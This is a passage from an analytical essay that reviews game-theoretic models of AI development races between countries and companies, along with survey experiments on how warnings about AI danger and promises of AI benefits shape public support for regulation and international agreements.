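A warning slows this race only if it is about the danger of going fast. If a lone fast developer brings a 20% chance of catastrophe instead of 10%, the loss L needed for restraint in the winner-takes-all case falls from 220 to 70. But if the chance is 10% at any speed, keeping the agreement is worth 45 minus a tenth of L, and cheating is worth 72 minus a tenth of L. No loss is large enough to prevent cheating in that case, because going slowly doesn't reduce the risk.

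So warning that AI might kill everyone gives people a reason not to build it, but gives no reason to slow down to someone who thinks another developer will build it regardless. Warning that hurrying makes this outcome more likely does give that person a reason to slow down. Karnofsky's advice to explain how AI could go wrong, and to insist on proof of safety before deployment, fits this result.

Developers may never start an agreement to go slow, even if both would keep it once it began. If one developer is already going fast, and a second fast developer would add no further danger, going slow is worth only 18 minus a tenth of L to the second developer in the winner-takes-all case, while going fast is worth 45 minus a tenth of L. Each developer would then hold back or race depending on which it expected the other to do.

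In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a report for the research organization RAND, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) work out when countries face this problem of trust and when they face a prisoner's dilemma. In their model, accelerating makes a country more likely to come first but creates an expected loss that both countries bear. They multiply the gain in the chance of coming first by the gap between the rewards for first and second place. If the result exceeds the expected loss, each country accelerates whatever the other does. Otherwise, either mutual restraint or a race can last.

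For example, if accelerating raises a country's chance of winning from 50% to 80% and first place is worth 100 more than second, restraint becomes possible when the expected loss from accelerating exceeds 30. Benefits that both countries would get cancel out of this calculation, so a cure that everyone could use would not by itself affect the race. In the worked example, the cure favors restraint because a catastrophe would destroy it too.

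Abraham and colleagues also let the countries choose repeatedly until one builds AGI. Restraint is then easier if careful development brings large benefits in the meantime and AGI is unlikely to arrive in any given round, because a country loses more by breaking an agreement that could last for decades. Telling both governments that AGI is imminent could therefore weaken an agreement, even if it convinces them that the danger is serious.

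### Does the case for racing defeat itself?

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that the assumptions behind the case for an American race to superintelligence also give reasons against it. Those assumptions are that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that governments know this and care above all about survival. If so, a rival has reason to attack the data centers before the project is finished. A system that escaped control would be stronger than any army. If a few people did control it, they could overthrow their own government, so even an American victory might end American democracy.

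In the terms of the worked example, whatever makes V enormous also makes L enormous, but raising both together doesn't change the incentive to race. Katzke and Futerman's argument therefore also needs haste to be more dangerous. They argue that AI would have to improve extremely quickly to give one country a decisive advantage, because slower progress would let others catch up, and that such quick progress would leave little time to develop ways of controlling it.

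They also doubt that a country racing alone would get the prize. If a rival's spies could steal its work, the rival would keep up, and if they couldn't, the rival might attack. The rival might hold off if it thought it could win the race, but then the race would be close, and the leader wouldn't have the time for safety work that Aschenbrenner hoped a large lead would provide.

They conclude that superintelligence presents a trust dilemma. In their illustrative payoffs, each country gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. (Their printed table, read in the usual order, reverses the last two numbers, which would make holding back the better choice even against a rival that races, but they state the opposite in the text.) The conclusion depends on the payoff of 2 for racing alone. Someone who thinks a country racing alone would probably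 win safely would set that payoff above 10, which would turn the trust dilemma into a prisoner's dilemma.

Another of their examples shows how much trust an agreement might require. The United States thinks it has a 90% chance of controlling a superintelligence, so building one carries a 10% risk of disaster. It sees a 20% chance that China will build one if it doesn't, which it considers just as bad, so it builds. By the same arithmetic, inspectors would have to convince the United States that the chance of a Chinese project was below 10% before it would hold back. Katzke and Futerman are optimistic about inspection because they expect such a project to look very different from civilian AI. That seems doubtful while the companies closest to superintelligence sell their most capable public models to ordinary businesses.

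### How bad a catastrophe has to be

Some people think a catastrophe would be far worse than losing to even the worst rival. Arthur Compton, one of the physicists who led the American atomic bomb project, discussed the possibility that the first test would set fire to the atmosphere. He said it would be better to accept slavery under the Nazis than to risk ending humanity.

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, ask how strongly a government would have to hold such a view before it preferred a moratorium on superintelligence. They assume that a developer who races and wins has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe, and that one who pauses and wins has none. They measure the cost of the catastrophe in multiples of the value of winning safely. For two equally capable countries, their formulas give these thresholds:

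| Conditions | Pausing is best if the rival pauses | Pausing is best even if the rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Winner takes all | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| Loser gets 30% of the winner's prize | 0.8 | 5.9 |
| Winner takes all, but luck matters more | 0.8 | 2.2 |

Between the numbers in each row, the countries have a trust problem because each will join a mutual pause but won't pause alone. If the winner takes all, a government is in this position when it considers a catastrophe five times as bad as winning is good. If the countries share even 30% of the prize, a catastrophe needs to be only half as bad for a mutual pause to be stable.

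In the last row, a speed advantage decides the race less reliably. Roussel and colleagues describe this as uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible, which is a little misleading because one of the countries always wins in their model. It is closer to uncertainty about whether racing would work, and a government that is unsure of that has less reason to take risks. Confident predictions that the faster side will win could therefore encourage racing even if they don't make the prize sound larger.

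When one country is well ahead, it may be confident enough to pause while the laggard races to overtake it. In that case, even a sincere offer of restraint from the leader could fail.

They conclude that a moratorium may be closer to countries' self-interest than people think, because expert statements, polls and government actions since 2023 suggest that the perceived cost of losing control is rising. Two of them work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for such a prohibition. Their conclusion assumes that nothing else changes, but presenting AI as both a danger and a prize can also raise the perceived value of winning. The conclusion therefore depends on whether perceived danger has risen faster than the perceived prize, which evidence about danger alone can't settle.

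### When knowing more makes a race more dangerous

Most of these models build on *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013). The paper models several teams, each with a random level of skill. Each team chooses a safety level from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). Its score is its skill minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds AI first. That team avoids disaster with a probability equal to its safety level, so a winner with a safety level of 0.7 has a 30% chance of causing a disaster.

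Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A team that loses to a successful rival gets 1 minus its "enmity", which ranges from 0 (it doesn't care who wins) to 1 (a rival's victory is as bad as a disaster). In the worked example's terms, L is zero and enmity determines the loser's share. A catastrophe can destroy the prize in this model but can never be worse than losing to a rival when enmity is 1, which tilts the results toward racing.

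The surprising result concerns information. Suppose that skill can add up to 2 points to a team's score, while abandoning every precaution adds 1. The formulas then give these chances of disaster:

| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows anyone's skill | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, full enmity | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Two teams, half enmity | 0% | 19% | 23% |
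| Five teams, full enmity | 60% | 67% | 67% |

A team that knows nothing about the teams' skill can't tell whether skipping a precaution would change the result, and usually it wouldn't. When every team's skill is public, two closely matched teams know that a small risk could decide the race. The leader then cuts its precautions until the runner-up would rather lose than take more risk. At full enmity, a leader who is 0.3 points ahead chooses a safety level of 0.3, which means a 70% chance of disaster.

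Teams that know only their own skill take risks mainly when they are weak, and a weak team wins only if all the others are weak too. But if there is little enmity between teams and skill matters little, it can be safer when teams also know each other's skill.

A company that warns of its new model's dangerous abilities, such as breaking into well-defended computers, also tells competitors how advanced the model is. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that teams keep such knowledge to themselves when enmity is high, though they concede that secrecy makes it harder to build the trust an agreement needs. They are more confident about reducing enmity, for example by sharing technology or merging projects.

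*Uncertainty Information and Risk in International Technology Races* (Trager, Emery-Xu and Park, 2024) points out that a country that overestimates its rival may put too much into capability and too little into safety. Accurate information sometimes helps, because a country that learns it is far behind may give up racing.

### Safer technology and desperate laggards

Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, added the option of waiting. In their model, two countries gradually learn about a risky technology. At any time, each can deploy the most powerful version it knows how to build, deploy a weaker version it understands better, or wait until it knows more. A disaster is always worse than losing, but how much worse depends on the enmity between the countries. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe suggest that Britain would probably not sacrifice safety to beat the United States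 to a new weapon, while Russia might.

In this model, making a technology a little safer can make the race more dangerous. In one calculation with fairly low enmity, both countries always deploy their most powerful version if each attempt carries less than about a 17% chance of disaster. Between 17% and 20%, the country that is behind waits. Above 20%, the leader waits too, and if the other country catches up, both deploy the weaker version. So safety research that cuts the danger from 21% to 16% can lead both countries to deploy a version they would otherwise have held back.

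These figures assume that the countries settle on the least dangerous stable outcome available, so they don't exaggerate the risk by assuming bad luck. The effect disappears once a technology is so safe, or a rivalry so bitter, that both countries would deploy it anyway. Better safety then means fewer disasters. Autonomous weapons could be a case where better safety raises the overall risk. Stafford and colleagues wrote that major militaries had held back from fielding fully autonomous weapons for fear of horrific mistakes, and that partial improvements might lead governments to deploy them while substantial dangers remained.

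A company that reassures people too early could have the same effect. If developers are holding back because they think a system is dangerous, telling them the problem is half solved may be worse than telling them nothing.

The country that is behind can be the more dangerous one. Stafford and colleagues compare countries in a race to runners. Runners who are level may not risk cheating, and those hopelessly behind give up, but one who is slightly behind may see cheating as the only way to win. Helping the trailing country catch up can therefore reduce the danger if enmity is high and that country is capable enough. If enmity is moderate or the trailing country is weak, leaving it behind is safer.

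In *The IAEA Solution*, Stafford and Trager (2022) model a deal that makes staying behind more acceptable: the laggard gives up one kind of technology, and the leader shares other discoveries in exchange. When the rewards of being first are high, the deal works only if the gap between the two is a certain size. A laggard that could soon win has little reason to accept, so describing a race as close may make a deal harder to reach.

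### When a bigger prize slows the race

In the worked example, a bigger prize makes restraint harder unless the loser gets at least about 70% of what the winner gets. *Existential Risk and Growth in AI Races* (Currie, 2026), a draft undergraduate thesis, finds the opposite. In its model, developers also race to come first, but each doubling of income is worth about as much to them as the last, and the loser gets a fixed fraction of the winner's income. If AI brings faster growth, they race less, because everyone becomes richer and has more to lose by dying, while the benefit of coming first stays the same.

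The worked example and Currie's model give different results because they treat "a bigger prize" differently. Doubling V in the worked example also doubles the gap between winning and losing, while in Currie's model the gap doesn't grow in terms of how much people value it. His version is more plausible for medicine and ordinary income, and the worked example is more plausible for military power. Currie finds it hard to imagine the United States persuading China not to race by promising enough economic growth for everyone.

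Currie also finds that a very dangerous technology can be safer than a moderately dangerous one, because people use it less, but only if they know how dangerous it is. This is probably the best formal argument for publicizing the danger claim. His numbers are less trustworthy. In one example, racing reduces humanity's chance of survival to about 25%, but even a benevolent planner would choose a course with only a 67% chance. Few people would consider it benevolent to accept a one-in-three risk of extinction in return for economic growth.

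### Racing without being in a race

People can race even when their incentives don't reward it. Katja Grace, founder of the research group AI Impacts, thinks talk of an AI arms race confuses what people are doing with what is in their interest. In *AI as a Trojan horse race*, Grace (2026) imagines champions playing chess aggressively at an event that gives prizes only for checkers. They are playing chess, but they aren't in a chess tournament, and anyone who wants a prize is making a mistake.

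She also compares the AI race to cities hurrying to drag wooden horses through their gates before their enemies do. Each horse may contain treasure or enemy soldiers. Seeing another city bring one in isn't a good reason to want the biggest horse for your own.

The worked example shows what such a mistake would look like. If the winner takes everything and L is 300, a developer who breaks an agreement to go slow can expect 42 instead of 50, so it is worse off even though it may feel that it is winning. Grace's distinction matters because developers use the race to justify imposing risks on others and to dismiss negotiation, claiming that their rivals will never stop. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 essay on the forum LessWrong, summarizes the excuse it disputes as "We'd like to stop, you see, but we can't."

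But Grace's point has limits under the same numbers. If the other developer is already going fast, going fast is worth 15 and going slow is worth −12. When both are going fast, neither is making a mistake given what the other is doing, and they can escape only if both slow down.

The atomic bomb project shows that a country can keep racing to build a weapon after it no longer has a rival to beat. American fear of a German bomb helped start the project. By the end of 1944, Allied intelligence had found that Germany was not close to having one, and in May 1945 Germany surrendered. The Americans still tested their bomb in July, though the ongoing war with Japan gave them another reason to finish it.

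### A catastrophe with no clear threshold

Experiments can test whether a shared danger makes real people cooperate. Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, divided 400 students in Germany into groups of ten. Each student could give the group up to 20 poker chips, ten costing €0.10 each and ten costing €1 each. Every chip given earned each member of the group €0.05. If a group gave fewer than 150 chips, every member lost €15 in a "catastrophe". A fair share of 15 chips cost a student €6, so each student was better off if everyone gave their share than if the catastrophe happened.

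The students first proposed a group target and pledged their own contributions, but the pledges were not binding. In some games the loss was uncertain, between €10 and €20. In others the threshold was uncertain, between 100 and 200 chips, and a spinning wheel determined it at the end.

| What the students knew | Average number of chips given | Groups that avoided catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold and loss | 151 | 8 of 10 |
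| Threshold only | 156 | 10 of 10 |
| Loss only | 77 | 0 of 10 |
| Neither | 80 | 0 of 10 |

Cooperation collapsed when the students did not know the threshold for catastrophe, but uncertainty about how bad the catastrophe would be made no significant difference. When they knew the threshold, each could see that a missing chip might ruin everyone, and 98% gave at least as much as they had pledged. With an unknown threshold, they proposed higher targets but gave about half as much, and most broke their pledges.

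Once a group had given 100 chips, each further chip lowered the chance of catastrophe by one percentage point. Where the loss was €15, that reduction was worth €0.15 to the person giving the chip, who also got the usual €0.05. Since the chip cost that person €1, they did better on average by keeping it. But each chip given was worth €2 to the group as a whole, so everyone wanted the others to give more.

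The experiment may explain why developers who agree that AI could be catastrophic don't agree on much else. No one knows which model, or how much haste, would trigger a catastrophe. Amodei's estimate of the chance that AI destroys humanity shows how worried he is, but neither it nor a more vivid account of the catastrophe would identify a line that companies could agree not to cross. In *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, Barrett and Dannenberg found that cooperation depends sharply on how wide the uncertainty is, so research that narrows it without eliminating it could help.

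The comparison with AI is loose because the students had equal resources and no prize for coming first. Their threshold was also real, whereas companies might suspect that a negotiated limit on AI was arbitrary. Other experiments suggest that people contribute more when they face an uncertain threshold than when they face none, so a vague warning can still be better than no warning.

### What the models leave out

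In most of these models, every player has the same view of the danger, but real developers disagree about it enormously. In the winner-takes-all example, a developer who thinks haste brings a 10% chance of catastrophe will hold back if L is at least 220, while one who puts the chance at 1% will hold back only if L is at least 2,920. A warning that persuades only the first developer doesn't secure an agreement, and it may leave the race to the less careful one.

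Danger can give a developer a reason to race if it is confident in its own safety. Suppose a developer thinks that its rival's AI would cause a catastrophe 20% of the time, while its own would do so 2% of the time if built fast and never if built slowly. If both go slow, the developer expects a 10% chance of catastrophe, because the rival wins half the time. If it goes fast alone, the rival wins only a fifth of the time, and the chance falls to 5.6%. This developer would race even if there were no prize, and the worse it thinks the catastrophe would be, the more reason it has to race. OpenAI's founders reasoned in much the same way about Google.

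Many of the models also have only two players. If ten developers signed an agreement and each independently had a 90% chance of keeping it, the chance that all ten would keep it is about 35%. Armstrong and colleagues found that extra teams usually increase the danger. However, when teams know only their own skill and skill matters a great deal, more teams can make a weak and reckless winner less likely.

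The people who make decisions for countries and companies may have different incentives from the public. Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that an American president has an election to win and may neglect the country's long-term interest. A leader who controlled the winning AI might also gain personal power that citizens would never have chosen to give. Shareholders can lose what they invested in a company but aren't liable for the rest of the damage it causes, however large. In the winner-takes-all example, if the people in charge expected to get the whole prize but bear only a tenth of the loss, they would choose to slow down only if the loss to the public were at least 2,200. Extinction would kill them too, but many lesser catastrophes would not.

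## What the message does to public opinion

A leader who would gain from racing may still hold back if voters would punish them for taking the risk. So the double message could matter by changing what the public wants, even if it never changed a developer's mind. This effect is also the easiest to test. In experiments so far, short messages have sometimes changed people's beliefs about AI a good deal, but they have had much less effect on what people want governments to do about it.

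### Danger and prize side by side

Most experiments show people either the danger or the prize. In *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI*, Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues (2021) also showed some people both. They surveyed 1,936 American adults in March 2020, more than two years before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

Everyone read a one-sentence definition of AI, and one group read nothing else. A second group also read that some people say AI can improve lives and solve many of the world's problems (the "social progress" message). A third also read that some people say AI brings many dangers and "could spell the end of humanity" (the "Pandora's box" message). The fourth read both messages in random order.

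Participants then rated their support for developing AI, spending public money on AI research, and banning AI altogether. Bingaman and colleagues reversed the answers about a ban and averaged all three into a score from 0 to 4, with higher scores meaning more support for AI.

| Message | People | Average support for AI |
|---|---|---|
| None | 469 | 2.50 |
| Social progress | 504 | 2.59 |
| Pandora's box | 490 | 2.41 |
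| Both | 473 | 2.55 |

Only the gap between the second and third rows was statistically significant, and it was small, with a Cohen's d (the gap divided by the typical spread of people's answers) of 0.17. At that size, a random person from the progress group would be more favorable to AI than a random person from the Pandora's box group about 55% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference. Neither group differed reliably from people who saw no message.

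People who read both messages ended up between those who read only about danger and those who read only about progress, slightly nearer the progress group. Bingaman and colleagues had expected the messages to offset each other. The averages are compatible with that, but also with the progress message having a slightly stronger effect. Given the group sizes and a correction for six comparisons, a gap had to reach about 0.15 to count as significant. The gap between people who read both messages and those who read only about danger was 0.14, so a somewhat larger experiment might have found that adding the progress message to a warning makes people friendlier to AI.

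The experiment also varied the pictures people saw. Pictures made no reliable difference on their own, but they did in combination with the text. Support was highest (2.70) among people who read about progress and saw images of Alexa and Siri. It was lowest (2.22) among those who read about danger and saw images of Skynet and Ultron, the murderous AIs of the *Terminator* and *Avengers* films. Some of that gap is due to chance, because these are the highest and lowest of sixteen fairly small groups.

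A single vague sentence is a weak treatment, as Bingaman and colleagues acknowledge, and a long news story might have a larger effect. The bigger limitation for the question of coordination is that they measured support for AI itself. Someone can want more AI research and also want strict rules for it, or even a treaty with China. The Charles Koch Foundation, whose founder has long campaigned for less government regulation, funded the study, but the findings are too modest to give any side much support.

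### An arms race with China

Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe tested a message about rivalry in a 2018 survey of 2,000 American adults, which they published in January 2019. All the participants first read that leading analysts believed an AI arms race was beginning, with the United States and China spending billions on systems for purposes such as surveillance, propaganda and autonomous weapons. Zhang and Dafoe then divided them at random into four groups:

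- **Control (510 people).** They read nothing more.
- **Nationalism (505 people).** They read that the United States should invest much more to stay ahead, and that a leaked memo by a national security official said China had put together the basic components for winning.
- **War risks (493 people).** They read that the two countries might rush to deploy military AI that they could not fully understand or control. Elon Musk then warned that national competition over AI was the most likely cause of a third world war.
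- **Common humanity (492 people).** They read the same warning about military AI, but with Stephen Hawking in place of Musk. He said that AI could be the worst event in the history of civilization, and also that researchers could create AI "for the good of the world" if they managed it properly.

Participants then rated two statements. The first was that the United States should invest more in military AI to avoid falling behind China, even if this made the arms race worse. The second was that the country should work hard to cooperate with China to avoid the dangers of a race, even if that meant giving up some of its advantages.

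| Group | Agreed on investing | Disagreed | Agreed on cooperating | Disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 49% | 14% | 49% | 16% |
| Nationalism | 48% | 17% | 46% | 19% |
| War risks | 46% | 20% | 50% | 16% |
| Common humanity | 50% | 13% | 51% | 15% |

Only the war-risks article had a clear effect. Zhang and Dafoe reported that it cut agreement with military investment by 27%, but the change was smaller than that sounds. The average rating fell from about 0.61 to about 0.45 on a scale from −2 to 2. The share of people who agreed fell by only three percentage points, while the share who disagreed rose by six. The article did not measurably raise support for cooperation.

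The nationalist article made no measurable difference to either answer. This is only weak evidence against the worry that race talk stirs up the public, because even the control group had just read that an arms race was beginning.

The last two articles come close to a test of dual framing, though Zhang and Dafoe didn't design them as one. Both groups read the same paragraph about danger, but only the common-humanity group also read that AI could do good. That group supported military investment about as much as people who had read no warning. A critic of dual framing could say that the mention of a prize canceled the warning, but the phrase "World War Three" may explain the whole difference between the groups, since Musk blamed competition between countries specifically while Hawking was talking about AI in general.

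Many participants saw no conflict between arming and cooperating. The correlation between their two answers was −0.05, where −1 would mean that support for one always went with opposition to the other. It was −0.12 in the war-risks group, so slightly more of them may have seen a conflict. Zhang and Dafoe concluded that anyone warning about an arms race needs to explain the trade-off, because a voter who hears only that a race is dangerous can support both a military buildup and a deal to avoid a race.

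### From beliefs to rules

A more recent experiment shows that a message can change people's beliefs much more than their political opinions. *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability* (Brodeur, Cook and Valenta, 2025) covers AI's potential dangers and benefits for the environment. The researchers recruited 2,142 Americans through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and gave most of them one of two kinds of short text.

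The positive text said that AI could cut energy use in American buildings by about 8% by 2050, and by 40% if combined with efficiency policies and low-carbon power. The negative text said that if every Google search used AI, the searches would use as much electricity as Ireland. For each text, half the readers saw the claims credited to a scientist and half to the news. A control group read nothing.

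Participants answered on scales from −100 to 100. Compared with the control group, their answers changed as follows:

| Opinion | After the positive text | After the negative text |
|---|---|---|
| AI will be good for the environment | +20.5 | −29.4 |
| AI will be good for humanity | +1.8 | −10.5 |
| AI companies should face stricter environmental rules | −4.2 | +5.4 |
| Government should subsidize AI-enabled heating and cooling | +15.4 | −6.3 |

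Beliefs about the environment shifted a lot in both directions. Support for regulation shifted only about a fifth as much, and it started at 42, which already leaned well toward stricter rules.

Brodeur and colleagues state in their abstract that positive messages lowered support for regulation, but the evidence for this is thin. They had predicted the direction of each effect in advance, so they used one-sided tests, which are easier to pass. On those tests, the increase in support after the negative text was significant (p = 0.027), but the decrease after the positive text was not (p = 0.069). On a two-sided test, neither result would have met the usual 0.05 threshold, though the increase would have come close.

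The positive text raised support for subsidies much more than it lowered support for rules, partly because the text and the subsidy were both about energy efficiency in buildings. But a correlational survey of 3,524 American adults, published in 2022, found a similar pattern in views of AI generally. People who expected more benefit from AI were more supportive of using it, but expected benefit did not drive their views on how to govern it. If that holds for dual framing, talking about the prize might increase support for AI without much reducing support for regulation.

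The negative text had wider effects than the positive one. People who read about electricity consumption became more pessimistic about AI's effect on humanity, which the text hadn't mentioned, and said they would use chatbots less. People who read about efficient buildings became no more optimistic about that effect. Brodeur and colleagues point out that the negative text was about AI in general and the positive one mostly about buildings, which may explain the difference. If it doesn't, the danger may influence listeners more than the prize, even when a speaker spends equal time on both.

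People responded almost the same way whether the claims came from a scientist or the news. This is weak evidence about how they respond to warnings from AI companies, whose motives they have more reason to question. Brodeur and colleagues describe AI's environmental effects as "dual narratives", but they didn't show anyone both. Much of what they measured was probably not strictly a framing effect, because the texts gave people new facts.

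People who fear AI tend to oppose it. In Zhang and Dafoe's survey, people's expectations about what highly capable AI would do to humanity correlated at 0.69 with their support for developing it, which is very strong for survey answers. Worry may turn people against AI, or people who already dislike AI may be more willing to believe bad things about it. The effects were much weaker in the experiments, which can separate these two explanations.

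Opinions about AI rules also depend on whether people think the existing rules are good enough, which messages about danger or prize don't address. *Understanding support for AI regulation* (2025) found that this judgment was among the strongest predictors of support for legal requirements in a survey about European Union rules. People who saw AI mainly as an opportunity seemed to form their view by assessing the policies, while ideology and emotion played a larger part among those who saw it mainly as a risk. A warning could therefore fully persuade someone without changing their vote, if they assume the EU is already dealing with the danger.

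### Safety or innovation

In December 2025, Lundgren and Tallberg surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States for *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026). They used a conjoint experiment, which makes people choose between options, whereas ordinary polls let them support everything at once. Each participant saw pairs of imaginary regulations and picked one from each pair. The regulations varied at random in whether they aimed at safety or innovation, whether governments or technology companies were in charge, and whether they were national or international. Lundgren and Tallberg used the choices to work out how much each feature mattered.

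People cared most about safety, picking regulations aimed at it roughly 56% of the time and regulations aimed at innovation roughly 44% of the time, a gap of 12 percentage points. Their preferences for governments over companies and for international rules over national ones were each only about a quarter as large. The preference for safety was about equally strong whether the rules covered AI at work, in policing or in war.

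A 56–44 split is a clear preference but not an overwhelming one, partly because most people wanted some regulation and many would accept the kind they liked less. When asked separately to rate each regulation from 1 to 7, people gave even the less popular features an average score above the midpoint.

Before each set of choices, participants read a balanced account of AI's benefits and risks in that area. In warfare, for example, AI might make attacks more precise but might also erode human control. So everyone received a mild version of dual framing, with ordinary benefits and risks in place of abundance and extinction. Because no group read only one side, the results show what people prefer after reading both but not how reading both affected them.

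People who thought AI was risky, unpredictable or likely to affect them personally preferred safety more strongly. Left-right ideology made no difference. This seems at odds with the European finding about ideology and risk, though the two surveys asked different questions in mostly different countries.

Wealthier and better-educated people in managerial or professional jobs preferred safety less strongly than everyone else. The people who run governments and AI companies come mostly from this group, so they may underestimate how cautious the public is. Lundgren and Tallberg conclude that the American approach, which favors innovation and leaves much to the market, fits public preferences less well than any other major power's approach, even among Americans.

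### Questions written by advocates

The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports much larger majorities for regulation. The institute campaigns for government oversight of advanced AI, so it has an interest in finding such support. It polled 1,007 likely American voters on June 10 and 11, 2026, with a margin of error of 4.2 points, and gave them a series of choices.

| Choice | Chose the first | Chose the second |
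|---|---|---|
| Mandatory safety standards, or no regulation | 78% | 8% |
| Mandatory safety standards, or a ban on more powerful AI | 66% | 21% |
| A temporary ban, or no regulation | 63% | 17% |
| Required safety review, or voluntary review | 65% | 22% |
| Standards led by government, or by companies | 62% | 24% |
| A local data center with safeguards, or one without | 73% | 6% |
| A local data center with safeguards, or a ban on it | 47% | 38% |

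The second and third rows, which record answers from the same voters on the same two days, show how much support for a ban depends on the alternative offered. Advocates can truthfully report either that voters prefer a ban to the alternative by more than three to one or that they reject a ban by three to one.

The institute describes a similar result as one ban in "two framings". 57% of voters wanted to ban a local data center when the alternative was one with no AI-specific rules, but only 38% did when the alternative was one with safeguards. The two questions offered different alternatives, so this isn't a framing effect. A person who prefers a data center with safeguards to a ban, and a ban to an unregulated data center, would choose the ban only in the first question, without changing their preferences.

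The same caution applies to the institute's main claim, that support for federal oversight ranged from 59% to 78% across eight wordings. The eight questions described different policies, so the 19-point range reflects differences in policy as well as wording. The least popular policy was national-security testing of the most capable models, and someone could reasonably want mandatory standards without wanting security agencies to do the testing. To measure the effect of wording alone, the institute would need to have described one policy in several ways to randomly chosen groups.

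The wording helped the institute's side. It described mandatory standards as a way to prevent AI from creating biological weapons or escaping human control, and no regulation as leaving responsibility entirely with users. Voters who chose standards were therefore choosing to prevent a catastrophe the question had just mentioned. The result still has some value because 78% to 8% is too lopsided for wording to explain all of it, but a less favorable question would probably have produced a smaller majority.

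Comparing two polls, both from groups that campaign for restraint, gives a rough idea of how much a question's format can affect the result. The AI Policy Institute found that 82% of voters agreed that companies should not build smarter-than-human AI until they can show that it can be controlled. In the Future of Life Institute's poll, 64% took a similar position. Some of the difference may reflect a change in opinion between the polls. But people also tend to agree with reasonable-sounding statements, so questions that ask only whether they agree often produce the largest majorities.

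In *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026), the FrameWorks Institute, an American organization that advises advocates on how to talk about social issues, aims instead to make people care about bias in AI systems, especially when it harms poor people and people of color. The institute treats fear of extinction as a misconception to correct because it gets in the way of this aim. It recommends defining AI as a computer process for finding patterns in large amounts of data, and adding that AI isn't conscious as humans are. It reports that, with their "existential fears pushed to the background", people can concentrate on what they can control.

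Although the advice came out in 2026, much of the evidence is older. The FrameWorks Institute reports that it surveyed 7,867 American adults between July 2022 and March 2023, comparing people who had read a message with people who had read none. It also interviewed 50 people in late 2022 and another 50 in 2024, and held group discussions with 36 people after the surveys. The messages it tested were about bias, the definition of AI, and values such as fairness and justice, and none contrasted catastrophe with abundance.

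The surveys found that explaining how AI works made people less likely to think that it is always accurate or doesn't need humans. The claim about existential fear depends more on the discussions and interviews. Some participants began by saying that AI might one day take over, and seemed reassured when they learned that it isn't conscious. That is a plausible account of how people reacted, but AI's lack of consciousness isn't a good reason to be reassured, because the researchers who worry most about losing control of AI generally don't think it would need to be conscious for that to happen.

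Hoes and Gilardi tested whether talk of extinction distracts people from AI's immediate harms. The FrameWorks Institute's online discussion groups suggest that, conversely, talking about AI as ordinary software with ordinary biases can make people stop thinking about extinction. Discussions among 36 people can't establish this, but it would be easy to test in a larger experiment.

### Opinion in late 2026

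Americans have heard for years that AI is both a danger and a prize, and they have grown more worried. In an AP-NORC poll published in October 2026, 64% of adults said AI was developing too fast, including majorities of both parties, and only 8% said too slowly. In a September Quinnipiac poll, 73% were at least somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. In a June AI Policy Institute poll, 56% of voters were more concerned about AI's risks than excited about its growth, while 18% were more excited. The share who were more concerned rose with age, from 41% of those under 35 to 73% of those 65 and over.

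American opinion used to be more evenly split. In 2018, Zhang and Dafoe asked Americans about AI that could do almost any economically relevant task better than a typical human, and found that 31% supported developing it and 27% opposed it. Brookings, a Washington research institute, says American opinion has turned "starkly negative" over the past year and, citing Stanford University's annual AI Index, that it is far more negative than opinion in other countries.

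The double message can't easily explain the change. OpenAI was already combining danger and prize in 2023, and people in other countries can hear Altman and Amodei too. Jobs, electricity bills, data centers and the run of accidents in 2026 are more plausible explanations. The message may still have shaped how people interpreted those events, as it may have for officials. But if danger and prize roughly cancel out when people hear the message once, as Bingaman and colleagues' averages suggest, repetition is unlikely to have caused such a large shift in one direction.

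The experiments can't show whether the effects last, because the researchers measured opinions immediately after people read the messages. Bingaman et al. and Brodeur et al. call for research on this question. In experiments on other political subjects, framing effects often fade within days or weeks, and faster when people hear the other side. Repeating a message could counter this, but none of the AI experiments did so over several weeks.

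Researchers can get closer to an answer without an experiment by surveying the same people more than once, as Brewer, one of Bingaman's co-authors, and colleagues did with an online panel. Americans brought up both progress and Pandora's box unprompted, and those who followed technology news were more likely to mention each. Following that news also predicted changes in their support for AI over time. But people choose what news to follow, so the news may not have caused the changes.

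Researchers can also ask new people the same question every day. *Support for AI Development* (Jones, 2024) describes an automated system that does this with American adults and publishes the results online. A daily series would show if support dropped on the day of a famous warning and recovered a week later, which a poll taken twice a year would miss. But the daily series still couldn't separate the effect of the warning from the effect of whatever event had prompted it.

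By 2026 it may also be too late to measure how people react to hearing the message for the first time. Bingaman and colleagues' participants had presumably seen films about killer robots, but few had used a chatbot or heard an AI company warn of extinction. Today almost any American who joins such an experiment has already heard both the danger claim and the prize claim many times, so even the control group has in effect received the message. A weak result now could mean that the message has little effect, or that it had already changed participants' opinions before the experiment.

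### Would voters support a deal with a rival?

Most of this research is about domestic rules, and people who want strict rules at home may not want to share them with an adversary. Lundgren and Tallberg's international comparison is more relevant. People in Brazil, Germany, India, South Africa and the United Kingdom preferred international rules for AI to national ones. Chinese participants preferred national rules, and Americans had no clear preference. The most important agreement would be between the United States and China, the two countries where the public didn't favor an international approach.

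Chinese participants were also the only ones without a statistically significant preference for safety over innovation, although they leaned that way (p = 0.072). Lundgren and Tallberg suggest that people in the leading AI powers see international rules as a threat to their country's position, much as people do with trade. Survey answers in China call for some caution, because supporting national rules there also means supporting the government.

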